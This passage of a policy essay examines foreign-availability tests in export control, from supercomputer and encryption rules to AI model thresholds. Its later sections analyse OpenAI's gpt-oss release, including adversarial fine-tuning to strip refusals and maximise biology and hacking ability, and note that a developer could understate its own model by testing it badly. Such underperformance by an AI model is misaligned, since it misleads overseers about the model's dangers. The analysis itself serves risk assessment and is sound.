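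### Why linked computers weakened the measure

The ratings of five of the 408-MTOPS personal computers added up to just over 2,000 MTOPS. Anyone could buy them, link them with ordinary network equipment to form a cluster, and download free software to divide up the work. The official formula had no method for rating a cluster, and whether five small computers could replace one large one depended on the job.

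A cluster works well when each computer can do its share alone. When a cluster breaks a code by trying every possible key, for example, each machine can take a different batch. Weather forecasting is much harder to divide, because the air in one region affects the next, so the computers must keep exchanging results. Goodman and colleagues described a test in which a cluster ran a weather model four times more slowly than a single-processor Cray supercomputer rated at only 500 MTOPS. Adding machines beyond eight did not help much.

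An official who added up the ratings would therefore overestimate what a cluster could do for a weather forecaster, but ignoring clusters would mean underestimating the computing power a codebreaker already had. Goodman and colleagues mostly left clusters out of their lower bound because clusters were less broadly useful than their combined power suggested. But they found that about two-thirds of the weapons research and testing programs they examined could run adequately on clusters of uncontrollable computers.

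The MTOPS rating largely left out memory, the speed of the connections between processors, physical size and ruggedness, all of which also affected what a computer could do. The paper proposed a list of the military applications worth protecting, with the features each one needed. Officials would remove an application once someone showed that it could run cost-effectively on machines whose export could not be controlled. It also recommended that the government review the limits at least once a year.

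A follow-up study in 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, tested the same three conditions. It proposed that officials judge each computer by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades, instead of its performance on the day of sale. This would have dealt with the two-processor machine that was later expanded to 18, but not with clusters. In July 1999 the administration raised the limits again, arguing that the computers had become too widely available to control. The administration still had no clear definition of "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

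When faster chips made an MTOPS limit too low, officials could raise it. But a higher limit could not fix the problem created by clusters, which weakened the link between the limit and what a buyer could do. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available ones. Under that definition, a control on powerful machines sold as single products would cover only part of the supply.

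### Three reports on foreign encryption

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit doubles the number to try. There are therefore about 65,000 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In the 1990s, US rules generally made it much easier to export products with short keys. American companies complained that foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. Officials wanted to keep the ability to read the communications of criminals and foreign governments.

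The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, studied the question together. They finished in July 1995 and released a declassified version in January 1996. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Presidential Review Directives*, Commerce assessed the markets and the effect of the controls on American companies, and the NSA identified and evaluated the foreign software. The Department of Commerce (1996) reported in a press release that the quality of foreign products "varies greatly" and that some did not give the protection they advertised.

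The study partly supported the companies' complaints. It found that American software still dominated world markets, but that customers had no way to determine how strong a product's encryption really was and sometimes chose a foreign product because it appeared stronger. An American company could therefore lose a sale to a foreign product whose label overstated its strength.

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) came from a committee of experts in law, intelligence and computer science, chaired by Kenneth Dam, a former Deputy Secretary of State. The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, and allowing exports of products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a common encryption method with a 56-bit key. It argued that widespread use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and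 would do more good than harm. That argument does not depend on how many foreign products were on sale in 1996 or how good they were.

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted products in the George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updating a database that the company Trusted Information Systems had started in 1993. They posted requests for information on internet forums and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, which provided most of the new entries.

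The survey found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods that the survey classed as strong, meaning stronger than DES. The United Kingdom had the most products, with 139, and Germany had 104. The survey also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

### What a count of products could show

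These numbers were good evidence that many foreign suppliers existed, which helps to meet each of the four legal criteria for foreign availability except comparable quality. Only about a fifth of the products used the stronger methods, so the total of 805 overstated the competition facing an American company that wanted to export strong encryption.

The increase since 1997 is also hard to interpret. The number of Mexican products rose from one to six because the researchers found five from one company, which had been in business since 1996. Some of the growth may therefore have come from better searching rather than new products. The survey also counted a toolkit for programmers and a finished email program as one product each, although they were useful to different buyers.

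Hoffman and colleagues wrote that foreign and American products were comparable in quality on average, with good and bad ones in both groups. Two of the survey's five authors worked at NAI Labs, the research division of an American security company. The lab had bought or downloaded a number of the foreign products over the years, but the report describes no systematic test of them and gives no scores. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, provided part of the funding. That is a reason to want more evidence for the claim about quality, though it does not make the count wrong.

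The NSA was better able to judge quality because it had experts who could take a product apart. It also had an interest in keeping the controls, since strong encryption makes its work harder. The public could read only the declassified version of its findings. People outside the government therefore had to choose between the agency's tests, which they couldn't fully examine, and a survey that published its list of products but hadn't tested them systematically.

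They could not easily settle the matter themselves. A programmer can check that a product carries out a published method such as DES correctly by comparing its output with a known answer. But the product might still choose its keys predictably, leaving an eavesdropper only a few to try, and the scrambled message would look just as random to the customer. To find a flaw like this, an expert usually has to examine the program's code or take the product apart.

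This makes sales weaker evidence of quality for encryption than for machinery. A chipmaker soon notices if an etching tool ruins its wafers, but a bank may never learn that someone is reading its messages. One Finnish company in the survey, Data Fellows, listed NASA and the US Air Force as customers, but it also sold antivirus software, and the list did not show which product each customer had bought.

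Sales were better evidence of commercial harm, because they showed that customers wanted stronger encryption and that foreign companies were making money from the American restrictions. Brokat, a German company, had captured half of the European market for internet banking software. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that Brokat got started by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers. Another company, Baltimore Technologies, sold a program that added 128-bit encryption to browsers that the export rules had limited to 40 bits.

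Both sides could therefore be right. A foreign product that is advertised as strong but has a hidden weakness takes business from an American company, while the NSA can still read its users' messages. If the government lifted the control because it wrongly judged that product a match, those users might switch to an American product that was as strong as advertised, and the NSA would lose access to their messages. An honest count of foreign products could show that the control was hurting American companies without showing that it had stopped working.

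### The loosening of 2000

The administration announced a major relaxation on September 16, 1999, and published the new rules on January 14, 2000. George Washington University's page on the 1999 project, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the survey as "arguably leading to changes in that regime". The timing fits, since Congress heard testimony on the survey's findings on June 10, 1999, three months before the announcement.

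But the controls were already loosening. Rules issued in 1996 had allowed exports of 56-bit products for two years under certain conditions, and the government relaxed the rules further in December 1998. That month the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement also simplified their joint controls on encryption. The survey gave supporters of decontrol a recent and memorable number, but there is little sign that it settled the argument about quality, or that the administration needed to settle that argument before acting.

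The new rules kept some controls despite the availability of foreign products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three parts of the policy: a government review of each product before sale, simpler reporting after export, and licenses that let officials examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern". Ordinary businesses abroad could get American encryption much more easily, while the government kept a say over sales to the buyers whose messages it most wanted to read. The review also gave officials a chance to learn how American products worked, information they could not demand from a foreign company.

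## AI rules that depend on what other developers' models can do

The disputes over supercomputers and encryption were about whether to loosen existing controls. Some AI rules are meant to settle part of that question in advance by specifying what should happen when another developer's model reaches a certain level. The US government put such a provision into an export rule in January 2025, and OpenAI put one into its safety policy that April. A code of practice for the European Union's AI Act has included a written test of equivalence since July 2025, but for a different purpose.

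### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned AI chips, but it also created the first US export control on AI models. A new Commerce Control List entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

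A company would have needed a license to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved exports to companies based in 18 friendly countries and refused most others. But the rule put no new limits on foreigners who used a model through its developer's service. BIS worried that someone abroad would get a copy of the weights, remove the safeguards and keep the model permanently.

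BIS used foreign availability twice. It set the threshold at 10^26 partly because the weights of models below that level were already stored around the world and similar models were "available from foreign sources", so controlling them "would be ineffective". In that passage, it named no foreign models and gave no test results.

BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that anyone planning to misuse AI could download the open-weight model and would have no reason to steal a weaker closed one. No company would have had to file a claim and wait months for an assessment, which is what happened with the etching tools. The exemption would have covered more closed models whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model. It had no immediate effect, because no open-weight model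 was known to have used more than 10^26 operations.

An American open-weight model would have loosened the control as much as a Chinese one, whereas the older foreign availability procedure requires a source outside the United States. A closed Chinese model would not have counted, however strong it was. That exclusion suits a control aimed at criminals better than one aimed at the Chinese government.

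### How BIS would have compared the models

BIS described the exemption in two ways, which do not always exempt the same models. Its general explanation exempted closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". Under Note 2 to the entry, a closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one.

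Lawyers' summaries differ in the same way. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs and Certain Closed AI Model Weights* (2025) describes a comparison of how powerful the models are. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a threshold, counted in operations, that can "float upwards" as developers publish stronger models.

Suppose the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a closed developer with better methods used 2 × 10^26 to train a stronger one. If BIS compared capability, the closed model would need a license. Under Note 2, the answer depends on whose methods determine the number of operations "needed". With the open developer's methods, the number is 3 × 10^26, so the closed model is exempt despite being stronger. With the closed developer's methods, matching the open-weight model might take only 1 × 10^26, and the closed model would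 not be exempt. BIS itself wrote that closed developers had private methods that got more capability out of the same computing power, so the problem was realistic.

The AI Safety Institute, which was then the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, and the Energy Department were to use "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" to determine which open-weight model was the most powerful. An exporter could then ask BIS to classify its model, or classify the model itself, relying on BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the two agencies. So a company with a commercial interest in the result could make the final comparison itself.

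An aggregate score can also hide a difference in the ability that led to the restriction. Suppose the aggregate is the average of three general tests and one hacking test. The open-weight model scores 90 on each general test and 40 on hacking, for an average of 77.5. The closed model scores 75 on each general test and 70 on hacking, for an average of 73.75. The closed model counts as weaker and becomes exempt, although it would be more useful to a thief who wanted to attack computer networks. Contamination would also favor exemption if the open-weight model had been trained on more of the public test questions, because its inflated score would raise the threshold for control.

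The rule also treated some closed models as equal to open-weight ones without any test. A company could train published weights further and keep the result private. The control did not cover the new model if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the Note 2 figure if that was higher. BIS wanted to protect ordinary customization of open-weight models. But few criminals could afford a training run of that size, so the private model might have abilities they could not get from the public one.

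Companies could still publish weights without a license, so one that could not get a license to send its weights to a customer in India could legally have posted them online for everyone, including that customer. BIS justified excluding open-weight models by saying that they were less capable than the best closed models and that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. Both points could stop being true, and BIS said it would keep monitoring them.

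Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS began to rescind it on May 13, told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The exemption therefore never affected the outcome of a real case.

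### Training compute as a proxy for capability

BIS called the number of training operations, often called "compute", a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It had some evidence for this, since research had shown that models with the same basic design tend to improve as developers use more compute to train them. Compute is also practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear.

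Other laws still use training compute as a proxy for capability. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk".

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the totals include the later stages of training.

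Entry 4E091 would not have covered those models, so it would not have required Anthropic to get a license to send their weights abroad. Yet they were far more capable than anything available in January 2025, when BIS predicted that models trained with 10^26 operations would make serious threats to national security much easier to carry out. The threshold might still have covered some dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, pointed out that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable may have used more than 10^26 operations.

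The drift occurs mainly because training methods improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, far below the threshold. A fixed limit on training compute therefore becomes too loose over time, whereas the fixed MTOPS limits on supercomputers became too strict as chips got faster. The Diffusion Rule's adjustment for open-weight models could not have helped, because it could only raise the threshold.

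Anthropic's figures also matter for judging foreign models, because a developer that gets leading results with less compute needs fewer advanced chips. BIS argued that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without such chips, which the United States could control. Even if that is right, an official can't infer that a Chinese model is weaker just because its developer could not have reached 10^26. A shortage of chips is still some evidence that the model is weaker, because developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

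Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base limits partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It tracks capability more closely than compute does, because it reflects what the training achieved and not just how much computation it used. But it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code by getting rewards for good results. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability. Outsiders would also need a version of the foreign model saved before reinforcement learning, which its developer might not have published.

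### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to change those requirements in response to a rival. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said that it "may adjust" them if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions:

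- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It must conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The trigger requires comparing both the models' dangerous abilities and their safeguards. A Chinese open-weight model could qualify if it were capable enough, and so could a closed American model with weak filters. A powerful model that a rival keeps in-house would not qualify, even if OpenAI knew about it.

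OpenAI did not say in that announcement what evidence would count as rigorous confirmation. A rival model's benchmark scores might show that it was generally strong without showing that it could help someone carry out a serious attack. To confirm the gap in safeguards, OpenAI would have to test how easily people could get harmful help from the rival model and run the same tests on its own.

The third condition tests marginal risk. OpenAI would have to consider what looser filters would make possible for its own customers, not only for people who already use the other model.

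The requirement to stay more protective would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot if a rival's were poor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of harmful requests and a rival's block 40 percent. OpenAI could drop to 45 percent and still be more protective. Only the judgement about overall risk would rule out a drop that large.

OpenAI makes that judgement itself. According to The Decoder, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's management decides. Public acknowledgement is therefore an important check, because it lets outsiders challenge the comparison if OpenAI explains its method. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

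When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to address its legal obligations, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. The new document uses legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on them, so OpenAI can apply it to a dangerous model that took relatively little compute to train.

Other developers have written similar clauses. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's could apply before the rival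 released its model, so Anthropic might have had to judge a model it could not test.

Google DeepMind was less specific, saying in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised their policies, so these passages show how developers have approached the problem but may not reflect current commitments.

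### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU's test spares developers from repeating safety work on a model that is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. It is unrelated to foreign competition. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the smaller ones similar protection, it should not have to repeat the safety work for each smaller model.

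The test is part of the safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers who sign the code agree to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models. They can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three requirements:

- The new model does not create materially different ways for serious harm to happen.
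- It scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have completed the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, although models that were on the market before the code came out also qualify. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, behavior and safeguards, which is easy if the model is its own but hard if it is a rival's closed model.

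A successful comparison reduces the developer's obligations. It can excuse the developer from having independent evaluators test the model, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. The developer also may not have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The developer makes the case for equivalence, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises. Because developers that pass the test may publish less, outsiders may struggle to tell how often companies have used it.

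The code's method of comparison is better than the Diffusion Rule's exemption in three ways. The new model must score at or below the reference model on every relevant benchmark, so its general knowledge score cannot make up for a difference in hacking ability. The code allows only a "negligible" margin, though it doesn't define that with a number. It also requires developers to consider differences that the benchmarks might miss.

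The benchmark requirement still has a weakness, because the developer benefits from a low score and so has little reason to spend money on better scaffolds or larger computing budgets that would bring out the new model's full ability. The same problem would arise if a company had to show that its restricted model was no stronger than a foreign one, since it could produce a false match by testing its own model badly.

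An official assessing foreign availability could use the EU code's benchmark method, but not its whole test. The code requires the reference model to be acceptably safe, so a Chinese open-weight model with no effective safeguards would be a poor reference. In a foreign availability case, that lack of safeguards often makes the model a substitute for the restricted one.

### Federal policy in 2026

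Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord that six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures all concern how a company manages its own models, and none, as described, requires it to compare those models with anyone else's.

The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which it completed in August 2026 but did not plan to publish. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models, perhaps because the administration wants more American ones. This exclusion is different from a rule that compares closed models with open-weight ones. A developer whose closed model was reviewed could complain that an equally capable open-weight model was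 not, but the exclusion alone would not entitle the developer to an exemption.

### Whether the least careful developer sets the standard

Critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported their objections alongside comments from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The basic worry about such clauses is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, because once one company publishes a dangerous model, the others are allowed to weaken their own protections.

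The Diffusion Rule would have been especially open to this problem, because the release of one open model could have exempted every closed model that was no stronger. A foreign government that wanted access to American weights might have encouraged one of its own companies to publish a strong model. Under clauses like OpenAI's, a developer that finds its safeguards expensive also has less reason to press a careless rival to improve, because the rival's carelessness could let the developer spend less on its own safeguards.

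Safeguards on one model can prevent misuse even when an equal, unprotected model is freely available, if some people would not switch to it. The usual reply, that a lone restriction protects nobody, is right only if all attackers would switch. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were easy. If all of them would find and run the unprotected model, safeguards on the other one prevent nothing. But if only 300 would go to that trouble, and the other 700 would try a popular service and give up if it refused, safeguards that stop 90 percent of those 700 prevent 630 cases of misuse.

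The number of people who switch can rise quickly, for instance when a company offers the open-weight model through a simple website. So the reply could be wrong in the month a model comes out and mostly right a year later. A developer that wanted to rely on it would need evidence about who was using the other model, as well as test scores.

Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits on capability, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The limits would not change if a rival released a model carelessly. But a developer that refused to join could still overtake the others, which is also the objection to one company restricting itself alone. Companies may therefore be more willing to accept the limits if they expect their strongest competitors to accept them too.

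## OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025: comparing a model with Chinese ones before release

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A company can't take back weights once it has published them, so before the release OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger model (called gpt-oss from here on) could become if someone trained it further, and whether people could already download a model as capable. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

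OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls a dangerous level of ability "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI investigated whether an attacker could train gpt-oss up to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also investigated whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

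OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High capability level even after extra training, so the company did not need to use its framework's clause about less careful rivals. OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss was unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests another such model already scored "at or near" gpt-oss.

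### Training the model to its limit

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI wanted more than that because people who download a model can change it. The researchers therefore trained two copies of gpt-oss, making one as capable as possible in biology and the other as capable as possible in hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one like gpt-oss from scratch.

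The researchers used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods. They trained the biology copy to search the web and answer biology questions, and the hacking copy on 264 security puzzles. They also made sure refusals did not hide what the models could do. OpenAI did not release either copy.

To judge whether gpt-oss could reach High, OpenAI compared the trained copies with OpenAI o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below that level. If gpt-oss was still weaker than o3 after the extra training, it should be below High too. OpenAI used the three Chinese models to judge what the release would add.

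### The biology results

OpenAI reported four main biology tests. The expert baselines are scores that OpenAI derived from people with relevant doctorates or similar expertise.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers to questions about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
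| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

The one-point lead over o3 means little, because o3 scored highest on that test too in the model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss. Every model scored below the expert baseline on both tests of finding errors in procedures.

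SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing, the only Chinese model these tests covered. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, but OpenAI added them to its own comparison partway through and found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss. The evidence that newer Chinese models had closed the small lead therefore came from OpenAI, which wanted to release gpt-oss.

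TroubleshootingBench is the clearest exception to the claim of a match. Scientists wrote its questions from procedures they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Even before the extra training, gpt-oss beat the Chinese models on it by more than chance would explain. The Chinese models came closer on ProtocolQA, which uses published procedures that a model may have seen in training. That exposure could have narrowed the difference, or gpt-oss may be better at the particular problems in the newer test. OpenAI's results do not show which explanation is right.

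### Why the hacking results say less about a match

The researchers compared the hacking copy only with o3. On professional-level puzzles, where the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text, the copy scored 3 percentage points lower than o3 with 12 attempts at each puzzle. The extra training raised its score so little that the change could have been due to chance. Other ways of drawing out its ability added at most 4 points.

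The models also attempted five simulated network attacks, and none succeeded without hints. This result supported OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was far below High in cybersecurity, but it could not show whether the models were equally capable, because they all scored zero. The hacking tests also included no Chinese model, so they could not show what the release would add to the open-weight models people already had.

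### When only one side gets the extra training

The Chinese models did not get the same further training, and on OpenAI's own biology tests they ran without the web browsing that the trained gpt-oss had. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst that the Chinese models could do.

For OpenAI's purpose, this error is on the cautious side. Suppose gpt-oss scores 60 after training and Kimi K2 scores 57 as downloaded. Training might raise Kimi K2's score to 62, and if it didn't help, an attacker could still use the original model, which scores 57. Either way, gpt-oss is at most 3 points ahead. If the comparison finds a match, training the Chinese model too should only strengthen that finding.

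The same numbers would be misleading as evidence that American models are ahead. Nobody had tried to get the best out of Kimi K2, so the 3-point difference might not be a real lead. An unequal test is useful when the disadvantaged model does well anyway, but a poor score could be due to either the model or the test.

The 3-point limit also assumes that OpenAI found the best that gpt-oss could do. If a more skillful attacker could raise gpt-oss to 70 and Kimi K2 only to 62, the true difference would be 8 points. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they might have fallen short, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. METR (2025), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before the release and noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains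 the model for its own work and publishes the result.

Other research suggests that further work on a model can improve its hacking ability much more than it did in OpenAI's tests. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker only eight hours of computing on one H100, a common AI chip. That was enough to raise an AI agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 percent relative to its starting point. The attacker could improve the agent in several ways, so further training does not account for all of the gain.

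The two results are compatible. Before the experiment, OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily to use tools and solve problems in steps, so further training had less to add. Many of the model's remaining failures had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. A model that starts with less of this training has more room to improve, so it would be unsafe to assume that the Chinese models would have gained as little as gpt-oss did.

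The biology scores rose substantially after training, but part of the increase came from the model no longer refusing. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Comparing scores from before and after training therefore mixes new knowledge with knowledge that refusals had hidden. To measure only what training added, an evaluator has to start from a version that doesn't refuse, and OpenAI included one in its tests.

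### One rival or every open model

OpenAI asked whether *any* open-weight model came close to gpt-oss on a given test. This standard is easier to meet than one requiring a single model to come close on every test. Suppose gpt-oss scores 60 on each of three tests, and three other models each score 60 on a different one of them and 40 on the other two. Each test then has a model that matches gpt-oss, although none of the three averages more than 47 across the tests.

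Whether that counts as a real match depends on the work. Someone who can split a job into separate questions can put each one to the model that answers it best, but combining the three is harder when one model has to carry out a long task alone. This distinction mattered for OpenAI's conclusion because OpenAI found that no open-weight model was consistently better than the others in biology.

Taking the best of several scores also inflates the result slightly by chance. If three equally good models are each scored with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will average about 2.5 points above their true level. Some of OpenAI's tests had confidence intervals several points wide. An evaluator can correct for the inflation by retesting the top-scoring model on new questions.

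All open models, including American ones, are the right comparison set for a decision to publish weights, because an attacker can choose any of them. The set also changes quickly. If OpenAI had finished a little earlier, its main rival would have been DeepSeek R1-0528, and the case for a match would have been weaker. OpenAI had also published no non-inferiority margin, so outsiders could not tell what counted as "near" or how large a lead would have stopped the release.

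### What outsiders could check

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations in total. METR submitted 17, six of them urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, for example by adding an uncontaminated test of laboratory errors. The review was narrow, because OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published.

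METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High. It pointed out that o3 was close to the threshold and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception. When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

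### How the findings have aged

Open-weight models including DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have since overtaken gpt-oss. The hacking results are the most outdated. In 2025, no model OpenAI tested could complete even its easier simulated attacks unaided, but by 2026 some models were completing the AI Security Institute's 20-hour network attack.

Today, a developer releasing a model as capable as gpt-oss could easily show that it added little, but would find it much harder to show that the best open-weight models are still below High. Wallace and colleagues expected this, writing that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

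OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed ones. If that lag also applied to biology, people could have downloaded a model that matched ChatGPT Agent in that field by early 2026. But general progress is weak evidence about a particular skill, so someone would have to test the open-weight models on biology.

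### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as how much open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. For example, a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if anyone can already find that information online.

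Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, estimates the existing risk, and lists the existing defenses. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own two worked examples, they found that in early 2024 open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a lot to the risk of fake sexual images of real people.

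OpenAI's comparison measured only how much ability gpt-oss added, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk. A model that is easier to run or customize, or better known, could be more dangerous than an equally capable one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that criminals may not know which available model would help them most, and that two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

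The main objection to judging releases this way is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, the best open model scores 40, and developers consider a lead of 5 points insignificant. Six releases, each 5 points better than the last, reach 70, and every developer can honestly report a small marginal risk. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

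The problem is worse if a policy counts only harm that a single model makes possible. Meta's February 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could each fall outside that definition because the other could enable the same catastrophe. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each company can say that its mine made no difference, yet some courts would hold all of them liable.

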